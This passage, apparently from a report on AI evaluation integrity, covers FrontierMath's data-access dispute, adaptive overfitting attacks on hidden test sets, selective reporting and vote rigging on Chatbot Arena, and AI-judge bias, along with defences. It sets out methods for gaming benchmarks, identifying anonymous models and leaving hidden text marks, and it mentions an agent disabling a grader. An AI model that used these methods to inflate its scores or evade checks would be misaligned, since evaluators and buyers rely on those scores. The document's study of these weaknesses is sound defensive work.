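5. The program runs the test, releases the agreed results and deletes everything else.

The evaluator never receives the model and the company never receives the questions, but both must trust the processor's manufacturer and hope nobody finds a way to extract data from the chip. The evaluator also needs to know that the company loaded the model it sells, not a version prepared for the test. A published fingerprint of the weights would help only if someone could compare it with the model customers use.

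Enclaves also make it harder to investigate a strange result. The company can't read the transcripts because they reveal the questions, and it may object to the evaluator reading them if they expose how its model reasons. If the enclave releases only a total score, neither side can check whether the grader rejected correct repairs or whether an agent disabled the grader. Agents that need the internet are also harder to test, because any connection out of the enclave is a possible leak.

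### Who could see FrontierMath

Technical secrecy doesn't help if the evaluator has agreed to show its questions to a company it tests. Epoch AI did this with FrontierMath, as it explains in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI commissioned, paid for and owned 300 problems. It could see the problems and their solutions, except for a holdout of 50. Epoch AI could test any company's model on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

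Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but received permission only shortly before OpenAI presented o3 on 20 December. OpenAI said in that presentation that o3 had solved about 25% of FrontierMath. Epoch AI added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper the same day, but didn't explain who owned the problems or who could see them.

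That came out in January 2025, after a complaint on LessWrong that many of the mathematicians had known nothing about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, replied in the comments that the organisation had made a mistake and should have "negotiated harder" for the right to tell them. He said the contract had barred Epoch AI from naming its funder or revealing OpenAI's access. Epoch AI later said that the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was paying. It had told some of them, but not systematically.

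The holdout set was also less protected than early comments suggested. Besiroglu described it as "unseen-by-OpenAI", and Glazer promised a test in which OpenAI would have had "zero prior exposure" to the problems. But Glazer also said that Epoch AI was still developing the set, and Epoch AI said in its formal statement that OpenAI would receive the 50 problems without their solutions. A company can still hire mathematicians to solve the problems, or run its own models on them many times and study the attempts.

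OpenAI had verbally promised not to train on the material. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, went further and wrote on social media that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all". Fortune (2025) asked OpenAI about its use of the problems but had received no reply by the time the article appeared. Glazer thought the o3 score was genuine but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test.

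Critics said that some of the mathematicians might have refused to help had they known that OpenAI would own their work. Others pointed out that a company can benefit from a test without training on it. *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, another LessWrong post, asked whether OpenAI had used the problems to check a process reward model, which marks each step of another model's reasoning. Readers of the first post added that a company with access can test many small experimental models and keep the changes that raise the score. Other companies could not do the same. Branford and Kraft see this as an unfair advantage and conclude that such behaviour "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation".

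Epoch AI argued in its defence that a benchmark of this quality is expensive to make, that it had approached several funders, and that an industry sponsor makes a benchmark more useful to the field. Besiroglu added that AI companies benefit from uncontaminated tests and that OpenAI had supported the holdout. The point about benefit has some force, since a company that contaminates its own test can no longer use it to tell whether its research is working. But it applies more to researchers who use the score as a guide than to marketing staff who want a high score at launch.

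Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they started work, and to publish such agreements itself. It has since done much of this. The website for a 2025 gathering where mathematicians would write harder problems stated that OpenAI was paying and could see most of the dataset, and *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* links to a statement on conflicts of interest. Epoch AI also withheld both the problems and the solutions for part of Tier 4, the hardest group. A grant from the foundation Schmidt Sciences supported a later FrontierMath benchmark of unsolved problems.

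The partial holdout also gave Epoch AI a way to look for signs that access had helped. When it tested GPT-5.4 Pro, it reported the results separately:

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Total problems | 290 | 48 |
| Problems OpenAI could see | 290 | 28 |
| Solutions OpenAI could see | 237 | 28 |
| Score where OpenAI had the solutions | 52% | 25% |
| Score where it did not | 42% | 55% |

On Tiers 1–3, the model did better on problems whose solutions OpenAI had, as one would expect if access had helped. On Tier 4, it did much worse on those problems. Epoch AI reports that neither difference is statistically significant. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems in two runs, five of them among the 20 that Epoch AI had withheld.

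These results make large-scale memorisation of the solutions unlikely. They can't rule out a modest advantage, because with only 53 solutions withheld in Tiers 1–3, chance alone could produce a gap of about 15 points. They also wouldn't show an advantage that raised both scores, such as using the accessible problems to choose better training methods. Branford and Kraft's verdict is therefore too sweeping about the scores, but it is more convincing about the original secrecy, because outsiders who don't know that a company has seen the questions have no reason to ask for separate results.

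### Promises in contracts

When Besiroglu disclosed the verbal agreement, one LessWrong reader urged Epoch AI to get it in writing. A contributor to FrontierMath answered that this would not be very reassuring, because it might be impossible to check whether OpenAI had kept its promise, and people often don't notice what data they are training on. Another reader thought a written promise would still be worth having, because a company would face more legal risk if a whistleblower revealed that it had broken a binding contract than if it had broken a vague verbal agreement.

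A promise not to train on the questions still leaves a company free to read them, store them and use them to choose between versions of a model. A stronger contract would forbid the company to view, retain or train on evaluation material without the evaluator's consent. In the repair test, under such a contract, the company's engineers could not open the logs of a run, and the company would have to delete the 190 tasks afterwards and could not put them into a training set.

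Each of these restrictions covers something the others miss. An engineer who has read a task can write a similar one from memory, even if the company has deleted the original. A stored task that nobody reads can end up in a training set by accident years later. The contract should also forbid the company from using the tasks for internal testing, which can happen without anyone training on the tasks or looking at them.

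A ban on viewing test questions can conflict with an AI company's duty to monitor its services for misuse. A test of whether a model can help with hacking looks a lot like an attempt at hacking. The company loses a safeguard if it switches off monitoring for the evaluator, but its staff may read the questions if it leaves monitoring on. The company and the evaluator could agree in advance on a few people, none of whom work on training models, who may examine flagged messages.

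Outsiders seldom know whether evaluators have obtained such terms. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note that companies usually give outside assessors access under individually negotiated contracts that the public rarely sees. They call for standardised terms of engagement and for auditors to have secure access to information about training. This could let auditors search the training data for test questions instead of relying on a company's promise. Their highest level of auditing would allow auditors to rule out serious deception by the company, but they say it is not yet feasible. For now, a contract can penalise cheating but does little to help evaluators detect it.

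### What outsiders lose

Secrecy can hide mistakes in the questions. A 2026 update to FrontierMath addressed errors in 42% of its problems. Hidden questions can also favour one company even if they contain no errors. Wohnig and colleagues give the example of two equally able models that each solve half of the tasks in a field. If the evaluator builds its test only from tasks that the first model solves and the second fails, the leaderboard will show the first at 100% and the second at 0%.

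An evaluator could produce this result by accident, perhaps by testing draft questions on one company's model and discarding those it fails, or could do so to please a client. Wohnig and colleagues warn more generally that private benchmarks shift authority to the people who run them, since they alone control the questions, the scoring and who may take part. Truong and colleagues are particularly concerned about private organisations that both run tests and sell consulting services or access to the companies they test.

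Publishing a few examples helps readers judge a secret test a little. Epoch AI has released 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems, which show what the problems look like but reveal little about the quality of the other 326. If the evaluator picks the examples, it may choose the best ones.

PeerBench's design deals with this more directly. Before a test, the validators publish a hash of each question and answer. A hash is a short code calculated from the text, and it changes if anyone alters a word. After the test, the validators reveal a random selection of the questions, and anyone can recalculate the hashes to confirm that these questions haven't changed. Because the selection is random, the share of faulty questions in it is a fair estimate of the share in the whole set. For example, if the repair test's evaluator revealed 40 tasks and outsiders found that 12 were broken, about 30% of the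 full set would probably be broken. The hashes show only that nobody changed the questions, so someone still has to read the revealed ones to find faults.

If an evaluator retired and published old questions, outsiders could eventually inspect every question, and this would add little cost if the evaluator had to replace those questions anyway. But hard questions are expensive to replace. A reader in the LessWrong discussion cited Epoch AI job advertisements that offered mathematicians $300 to $1,000 per problem, and estimated that FrontierMath cost $400,000 to $2 million in total. At those rates, paying authors to replace a fifth of the 290 problems in Tiers 1–3 would cost about $17,000 to $58,000, not including the cost of checking the new problems. A well-funded evaluator could afford that, but it may have more trouble finding enough mathematicians who can write such problems.

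The repair test's evaluator should publish its tasks when it retires them, although errors would then be found only after buyers had relied on the scores. That is too late for a test that decides whether a company may release a model. The evaluator of such a test would need outside experts to read the tasks in confidence before anyone relies on the scores, even though each extra reader could leak them.

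## Repeated submissions and selective reporting

An evaluator reveals a little about its hidden questions every time it reports a score. Suppose a company learns that its system solved 133 of the repair test's 190 tasks, changes one setting, and learns that the new version solved 136. The change probably suits those tasks, even though nobody at the company has read them. Repeating this hundreds of times can produce adaptive overfitting. The company can also benefit from repeated testing without learning anything about the tasks, by submitting many versions and publicising only the one that scores highest by luck.

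### How scores reveal hidden answers

Imagine a test of 1,000 hidden yes/no questions whose evaluator scores every answer sheet it receives. Somebody who knows nothing about the subject can score about 60% in three steps:

1. Submit 100 sheets of random answers and note each score.
2. Reverse every sheet that scored below half, so that each yes becomes a no and each no becomes a yes.
3. Answer each question the way most of the 100 sheets now do.

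A random sheet has 500 right answers on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 16. Reversing a sheet with 490 right answers gives one with 510, so after step 2 no sheet has fewer than 500. The average rises to about 512.6, because scores roughly follow a bell curve, where the average distance from the middle is about 0.8 standard deviations. Each sheet therefore has about a 51.3% chance of being right on any given question.

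That is a tiny advantage, but the majority vote adds up 100 of them. On each question, about 51.3 of the 100 sheets are right on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The majority vote is therefore right about 60% of the time, if a coin toss settles ties.

A company could do the same with an AI system by programming it to turn the wording of each question into an arbitrary but repeatable yes or no. The combined system would score 50% on new questions, because it has learned only which guesses happened to score well on the hidden set.

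*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) used this version of the attack to test defences. An earlier version, in *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), discards the low-scoring sheets instead of reversing them, which would give about 57% here.

The attack works because the final sheet depends on earlier scores. If somebody fixed all 100 sheets in advance and reported the best, luck would lift the score only to about 54%. The difference grows with the number of submissions:

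| Random sheets submitted | Best single sheet | Majority combination | Either one on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54% | 60% | 50% |
| 400 | 55% | 69% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 79% | 50% |

When an evaluator scores *k* submissions on *n* questions, the error in the scores grows in proportion to √(log *k*/*n*) if the submissions are fixed in advance. If each submission can depend on earlier scores, an attacker can make the error grow in proportion to √(*k*/*n*). Because log *k* grows slowly, an evaluator can safely score a great many fixed submissions, but far fewer adaptive ones.

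Rounding the scores does little to stop the attack. Blum and Hardt show that it still works if the reported scores are accurate only to within 1/√*n*, or about 3 percentage points for 1,000 questions. Adding possible answers to each question helps more. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* describes an attack whose guaranteed gain shrinks in proportion to the number of possible answers. Random guessing would be useless in the repair test, where almost every random edit fails. But a company that tries 100 small changes and keeps those that raise its score is doing something similar, perhaps without realising it.

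### Publishing fewer scores

The Ladder, the method that Blum and Hardt propose, limits what each submission can reveal. The evaluator chooses a step size and keeps a record of the last published score. If a new submission beats that score by more than the step, the evaluator publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise it repeats the old one. With a step of 0.01, three submissions would produce these results:

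| Measured accuracy | Accuracy needed for a new score | Published score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.712 | Any | 0.71 |
| 0.716 | Above 0.72 | 0.71 |
| 0.731 | Above 0.72 | 0.73 |

The company can't tell whether its second submission was slightly better than the first or much worse. Since accuracy runs from 0 to 1, the published score can change only about 100 times, however many versions the company submits. The random sheets also become nearly useless, because once one of them has set a good score, few others beat it.

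Blum and Hardt measure the Ladder's accuracy by its leaderboard error, the largest gap at any point between the published score and the true quality of the best submission so far. They prove that this error is very likely to be at most a constant times

(log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3).

The number of submissions now appears only inside a logarithm. If the constant is 1, the formula gives an error bound of 0.23 for 100 submissions on 1,000 questions and 0.25 for 10,000. Extra submissions therefore add little to the bound, but an error of 23 percentage points would be far too large for a useful ranking. The bound becomes small only for much bigger tests. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error smaller than one proportional to √(log *k*/*n*), even when the submissions are fixed in advance.

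The Ladder did better in tests than its guarantee. Blum and Hardt built a version that sets the step automatically with a statistical test and attacked it on 4,000 simulated questions. Scores on the ordinary leaderboard soon became badly inflated, while the Ladder's error stayed small. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a photo-quality contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. The Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle had, so it did not distort the results of an honest contest.

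Hardt describes how a cleverer attacker can still get past the Ladder. The attacker already knows the answers to some easy questions, gets them wrong at first, and then corrects a few at a time, so that new submissions keep improving by enough to earn new scores. Hardt's Shaky Ladder adds random noise to both the comparison and the published score, which makes it harder to tell a useful guess from a lucky one. Its error is O(1/*n*^0.4), ignoring logarithms, where *n* is the number of questions. Halving that bound takes about 5.7 times as many questions, compared with 8 times for the original Ladder.

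In Hardt's simulations, noise with a standard deviation of 3/√*n* neutralised most of the attack. On a test of 1,000 questions, this standard deviation is about 9.5 percentage points, which would hide most differences between leading systems. The method suits tests with hundreds of thousands of questions better than tests with hundreds.

The original Ladder also fails most clearly on small tests. In *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions*, Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016) simulated a medical data set of 120 cases with 1,000 measurements each, and used about a third of the cases as the public test. They shuffled the outcomes so that no measurement could predict anything. Their attacker first submitted models that each used one measurement, and kept the measurement from the model that last changed the Ladder's published error. It then tried adding each of the other measurements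 to that one, and so on. After ten rounds and nearly 10,000 submissions, the published error was about 0.4, while the true error was about 1.

Chaibub Neto and colleagues suggest publishing the average score over random resamples of the test instead of the exact score, which blurs each jump. The attack also assumes unlimited submissions, so a limit of a few per month would make it impractical. The 190-task repair test should have such a limit whether or not it uses the Ladder.

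### How much adaptive overfitting happens in practice

Kaggle provides a way to measure the problem because it splits each hidden test set in two. Competitors see their scores on the public part during the contest, and Kaggle ranks them at the end on the private part. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) describes this split as a precaution against overfitting. If competitors have fitted their models to the public part, their scores should be lower on the private part.

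Some competitors in machine-learning contests tune their entries to the public leaderboard. In a contest to detect the Higgs boson in particle-physics data, one team led the public ranking but finished eighth. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team said it had "played" the public leaderboard by adjusting its settings semi-automatically. But such cases seem to be uncommon. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared public and final results in more than 100 Kaggle competitions in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

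Image recognition offers a longer test, since researchers tuned their models on the same public images for years. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, collected new images for a popular benchmark by following its original method as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 4 to 10% on the new images, but newer and more accurate models lost less. This is evidence against adaptive overfitting as the cause, which should have affected the newest models most because their designers had seen the most earlier results.

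*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) found the same on ImageNet, a larger collection of labelled photographs. Models scored lower on the new test, but their ranking hardly changed, so the old scores could still be used to pick the best models even though they overstated accuracy on new photographs. Each extra point on the old test went with more than one point on the new one. Small differences in the images probably explain the drop better than years of reusing the old test.

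Several things may explain why real damage is so much smaller than the worst case. Few researchers submit random guesses. Many use the test only to check whether a new model clearly beats their last one, which, as Blum and Hardt point out, is in effect running the Ladder on themselves. ImageNet also has 1,000 categories, which makes guessing harder.

Tests of AI agents often lack these protections because each task is expensive to write and run, and their hidden sets are small. By 2024, ARC Prize had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private puzzles, and its organisers acknowledged a risk of overfitting, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on past Kaggle contests, uses the contests' private rankings because some entries had overfitted to the public ones.

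Evidence from language tasks is thinner and mixed. *MS MARCO* (2021), a study of a benchmark for search systems, retested the entries on 45 new queries, and the public leader came third or fourth on average, depending on the measure. With so few queries, chance could explain much of that. In *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026), an entrant in a Kaggle contest for language models reports a best private score of 0.860 from a version that scored 0.844 in public. The entrant's public favourites scored 0.852 to 0.856 there, so choosing by public score would have missed the best version. One entrant's record can't show how common this is.

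A developer can also overfit without changing the model, by tuning the prompt, the written instructions that go with each question. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied this with eleven open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. It found that the winning prompt's score on the questions used to choose it could overstate its performance, and that reporting this score could change the conclusion about whether tuning had helped.

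Zhang and colleagues propose freezing a shortlist of prompts before introducing a separate set of questions. The tester repeatedly splits these questions in two, uses one part to decide how much weight each prompt gets, and scores the weighted result on the other. The average score over many splits includes the effect of choosing among prompts without being inflated by lucky choices. This corrects the score if the tester is honest and keeps the whole shortlist, but an outside evaluator often sees only the winning version.

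### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into scores

Selective reporting became a public controversy at Chatbot Arena, a website launched in 2023 and now called Arena. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Because visitors can ask anything, there is no fixed list of questions for a company to steal.

A simple count of wins would be unfair, since some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model *i* a positive strength π*ᵢ* and assumes that

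P(*i* beats *j*) = π*ᵢ*/(π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*).

A computer finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely. Suppose model A beats model B two times in three, and B beats C two times in three. Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 fit these results, so A should beat C four times in five, even if voters have never compared them. Arena then converts the strengths to a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess, on which a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of contests.

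The calculation relies on each model's votes being a fair sample. A company that tests many versions and reports only the highest score breaks this condition, even if every vote is honest.

### Why the best of 27 scores too high

Suppose a company submits 27 equally good versions. Each version's score is its true strength plus luck, and the standard error measures the typical size of that luck. Each version has a 97.7% chance of scoring less than two standard errors too high, so the chance that all 27 do is 0.977^27, or about 54%. The company therefore has a 46% chance that at least one version scores more than two standard errors too high. On average, the highest of the 27 scores is almost exactly two standard errors too high.

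For a model with 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest of 27 such scores would be about 13 points too high. In the repair test, the score of a version that can solve 70% of tasks has a standard error of about 3.3 percentage points. The best of 27 such versions would score about 77% if the errors in their scores were independent.

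On a fixed test, luck usually isn't independent across versions of the same model, because they tend to fail the same questions. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates that 27 related versions call for the same caution as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how alike they are. Arena gives each version its own requests and voters, so luck there should be closer to independent.

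Outsiders rarely know how many versions of a model a company tried, so Yang and Chen ask how many hidden attempts it would take for luck to become a reasonable explanation of a published lead. They applied this to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models on fixed tests, and examined 394 claims that one model was better than the next one down. In 391 cases, the lead was too small to be convincing even if the company had made only one attempt. One of the other three leads would no longer be convincing if the company had tried three or more versions. Hidden selection therefore matters for few of these claims, mainly because luck could explain most of the leads even without it.

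### What *The Leaderboard Illusion* found

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated how much private testing companies did on Arena. The researchers combined public releases, their own records and battles collected from the website. The data covered about two million battles, 243 models and 42 providers from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of them worked for Cohere, which has its own models on Arena, so they had inside experience and a commercial interest.

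Arena's published data left out private battles. To find the hidden models, the researchers collected battles themselves from January to March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. They acknowledge that this method can misidentify a model. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google over the whole period. They also counted 16 Meta versions on Arena's image leaderboard, for a total of 43. They found none from academic laboratories.

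A company could test these versions, see the scores privately and publish only the one it liked best. To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues secretly submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Arena objected, correctly, that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap. This doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that can publish the higher score and hide the lower one gains even when the difference is due entirely to luck.

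Companies also received unequal amounts of data. Google and OpenAI models received an estimated 19.2% and 20.4% of the data, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. A single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, while no model from the start-up Reka exceeded 3.3%. A company that ran its own model saw every request sent to it, but one whose model ran on another firm's servers could request only 20% of the data from Arena. Adding private versions also brought in more requests. When the researchers increased theirs from one to three, their share of Arena's requests rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

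This data is useful because visitors repeat themselves. Of the requests that the researchers received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. The researchers trained three copies of a model on different mixtures of Arena data and other material, then compared them with one of Meta's Llama models on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 requests drawn from Arena and marked by an AI judge:

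| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, the academic test, did not improve. This suggests that the models had learned what Arena's visitors ask and like. The gain may still have some value, since a chatbot that suits Arena's visitors may please other people too. Arena also pointed out that ArenaHard involves no human voters, so the 112% relative gain is not a gain on Arena itself.

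Singh and colleagues also criticised how Arena retired models. Arena had officially listed 47 as retired, but they found 205 that had almost stopped appearing in battles. Bradley–Terry scores can become inaccurate if visitors' requests change after a model is retired, because its results reflect only the earlier requests. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, removing one model halfway through changed the final ranking. Scores also become unreliable when removals leave two groups of models with few opponents in common.

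The researchers made five recommendations:

1. Publish every result permanently, including those of private versions.
2. Set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time for each company.
3. Remove models at the same rate whether they are proprietary, open-weight or fully open-source.
4. Choose battles to reduce uncertainty in the ranking instead of favouring the large companies' models.
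5. Publish a full list of removed models.

### Llama 4 and Arena's reply

In April 2025, Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Arena, but users were puzzled because it seemed worse than some lower-ranked models. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that Meta had apparently entered a slightly different version "optimized for conversationality". The score may have accurately measured how much voters liked that version, but buyers could learn little from it about the one they could use.

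Testing many versions privately is a separate problem from submitting a version that differs from the released model. If Meta had published all 27 scores, readers would have known how many versions it tested, but not whether the winner was the model it released. Checking that the two models matched would have prevented the confusion over Maverick, but Meta could still have picked the version with the luckiest score out of 27.

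Arena rejected much of the criticism in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. It said that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any company could test as many versions as capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere test nine. This weakens the charge of a secret privilege, although small laboratories will still test less if they have fewer versions or don't know that they're allowed to. Arena also said that open models made up 40.9% of its data, not 8.8%. Most of that gap comes from different definitions of "open", since Singh and colleagues' figures for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%.

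The main dispute was over the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues summarise their simulation in one place as showing a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and in another as about 50 points from 20. Arena replied that these numbers depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differed. It estimated that a company testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes each would gain about 11 points. The simple calculation for equally good versions gives about 14, so Arena's figure is plausible as an estimate of the gain from luck alone.

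Eleven points can still matter in a crowded part of the ranking. Four models stood within the 17 points between Cohere's identical copies, so a company might gain two or three places. Arena argued that the advantage disappears as new votes arrive. If a score is 13 points too high after 3,000 votes, the excess would fall to about 6.5 points after 6,000 votes and about 1.3 after 30,000. But a company is likely to advertise its score at launch, when the excess is largest.

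Arena also argued that a good test should help companies find their best models. When the versions really differ, part of the winner's lead is real and will remain when new votes are collected. But the lead shows only that Arena's voters prefer that version. A company choosing among 27 versions may pass over one that is better at tasks those voters rarely request.

In September 2025, Arena, then called LMArena, revised its policy to admit only generally available models to the leaderboard (LMArena, 2025). The policy in force in 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, makes an exception for models that visitors can try on Arena shortly before their official release. The company must confirm in writing that the early model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena will remove the model if it finds a difference. Companies must also keep a listed model available for at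 least 30 days. These rules address the Llama 4 problem directly, although a written promise is weaker than a technical check.

Arena has adopted less of what Singh and colleagues recommended:

| Recommendation | Arena's policy in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every private result | Arena gives private results only to the company, which may withdraw a version during testing |
| Limit private versions | Companies may test several, within Arena's capacity; the policy gives no number |
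| Remove models at equal rates | Arena may retire models for reasons such as age or price; the policy sets no equal rates |
| Choose battles to reduce uncertainty | Public models usually have equal chances, with adjustments for accuracy and visitors' experience |
| List removed models | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena has also started to label some scores as preliminary. In its 2025 reply, it planned to apply the label when a company had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, and to remove it once the released model had received 2,000 new votes. Under the 2026 policy, the label applies to every model tested privately before release, but the threshold for removing it is only "enough" new votes. Readers can tell from the label that a score may fall, but not whether the company chose the model from 2 versions or 40.

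The repair test's evaluator could give that information by printing next to each score how many versions it tested. It could also set aside some of its hidden tasks and use them only once, on the version the company releases. Setting aside 100 of the 190 would remove the advantage of picking a lucky version, but the final score would be less precise, with a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points instead of 3.3. The evaluator would then need new tasks for the company's next release.

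## Manipulating human voters and AI judges

An evaluator's ranking will be wrong if somebody has manipulated the judgements behind the scores, even if the evaluator keeps its questions secret and publishes every result. On the repair test's second leaderboard, visitors choose between two repairs without knowing which systems wrote them, and an AI judge marks the repairs for readability. A company can try to influence the visitors or the judge.

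### How voters recognise an anonymous system

Arena's anonymous voting prevents favouritism only if visitors can't tell which model wrote which answer.

The simplest way to identify a model is to ask it. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), researchers from Google and four universities asked seven models "Who are you?", and over 90% of each model's answers revealed its family or maker. Arena ignores votes when an answer contains a model's name, so the researchers also tried to recognise models by their writing. They collected 50 answers to each prompt from each of 22 models and trained a simple classifier on how often each word appeared. With the best prompts, it identified most models with more than 95% accuracy. Answer length alone gave about 70% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

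A company can recognise its own model more easily, because it can record everything the model writes and look up each answer in that record, or train the model to leave a hidden mark in its text.

### How many false votes change a ranking

Suppose systems A and B have met in 3,000 battles and won 1,500 each, so their ratings are equal. An attacker then adds 150 false wins for A. On Arena's scale, A's lead becomes

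400 × log₁₀(1,650/1,500) ≈ 17 points.

The standard error for 3,000 votes is about 6 points, so readers would probably take this for a real lead. If the two systems had 30,000 honest votes, the same 150 false votes would move the gap by less than 2 points. A newly listed system is therefore the easiest to promote, because it has few votes.

Casting 150 votes for one system takes more work than it seems, because the attacker can't choose which systems appear. With 129 models and equal chances, each model appears in about one battle in 65, so the attacker would have to request nearly 10,000 battles. The Google and university researchers estimated the effort by adding false votes to a record of 1.7 million real ones:

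| Change in rank | False votes | Battles requested |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Moving a leading model by one place usually took fewer than 1,000 votes, but moving the third-placed model, which already had 77,509 votes, down to fourth took 3,125 more.

Attackers can also help their model by voting in battles where it doesn't appear, because the Bradley–Terry calculation fits all the votes together. If the target has often beaten model B, false wins for B over model C make B look stronger, so the target's earlier wins over B count for more. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who tries to identify every model and always casts the vote that most helps the target. With 20,000 votes, the target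 rose about ten places, compared with about four when the attacker voted only in the target's own battles. It still rose five or six places when none of the battles included it.

These gains came mostly in the lower half of the ranking, from a typical starting rank of about 92nd out of 129, so they don't show that anyone could move a model up ten places near the top. However, Min and colleagues report that a few hundred votes can be enough to improve a model's rank.

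A ranking can depend on a few votes even when nobody is cheating. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, looked for small sets of votes whose removal would change the leader. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two was enough. In each of those two votes, one of the two leading versions of GPT-4 had lost to a model ranked in the forties. On MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert voters, changing the leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. Replacing human voters with an AI judge didn't consistently make the rankings more or less fragile.

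An attacker can't delete other people's votes, and the Arena figure describes a near tie between two versions of the same model. So the finding is better evidence that first place can be meaningless than that rigging is easy. Attackers gain less from a few votes when an evaluator reports near ties as ties.

### Making false votes expensive

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* divides the cost of an attack into three parts:

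cost = accounts × price per account + requests × price per request + cost of the classifier.

Without defences, an attacker needs only one account and pays almost nothing per request, so the total cost is about $440 for the classifier. Requiring logins makes each account more expensive, because every account needs its own email address or phone number. Rate limits increase the number of accounts an attacker needs. If each account could make only 100 requests, making 45,000 requests would take 450 accounts. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to block automated visitors, add a small cost to every request.

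Arena could also ignore votes on prompts that somebody has already used. The researchers estimate that training a new classifier for each prompt would cost an attacker about $2.20 per prompt, or $99,000 for 45,000 requests. This estimate may be too high, because an attacker may not need a new classifier each time. When Min and colleagues tested their classifier on real Arena answers to prompts it had not seen in training, it correctly identified between 22 and 30 out of every 30.

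Anomaly detection looks for voters whose choices differ from those of ordinary visitors. It caught simulated attackers who voted at random in battles that didn't include their target, but not those who followed the public ranking in those battles. One proposed remedy is to publish a slightly altered ranking. Attackers who copy it then vote differently from ordinary visitors and are easier to spot, but honest readers get a less accurate ranking.

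Min and colleagues tested several other defences. Suspending voters who made the same choice 100 times in a row removed 80% of the gain from the simplest strategy, though an attacker can avoid suspension by varying the choices. Another filter discarded any vote against a model that had been expected to win more than 70% of the time. The more advanced strategies still gained six or seven places despite this filter, which also discards honest votes with unexpected results.

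Hiding the models' identities better was a fairly effective defence. The advanced strategies gained eight places when the attacker couldn't identify the models in a tenth of the battles, but four to six when it couldn't identify them in half. An evaluator could make answers harder to recognise by rewriting them all in the same style, but voters would then be judging the rewritten versions.

Both studies tested their attacks on copies of the leaderboard. Arena said in January 2025 that it knew of no attempts to manipulate its ranking. It already had bot protection and rate limits, and was adding logins and CAPTCHAs. Arena's statement is only mildly reassuring, because an attacker who imitates ordinary voters is hard to notice. None of these defences would stop a company from paying a large number of real people to vote.

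### Three faults in AI judges

Using an AI judge avoids dishonest voters, because the evaluator chooses the judge. But the judge can still give misleading marks, for three reasons.

Some AI judges have fixed biases, such as preferring longer answers, whichever answer comes first, or text like their own. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) cites research by Panickssery and colleagues which found that models that are better at recognising their own writing favour it more strongly. An evaluator can measure a fixed bias by giving the judge pairs of answers that differ only in length or order, and then correct for it.

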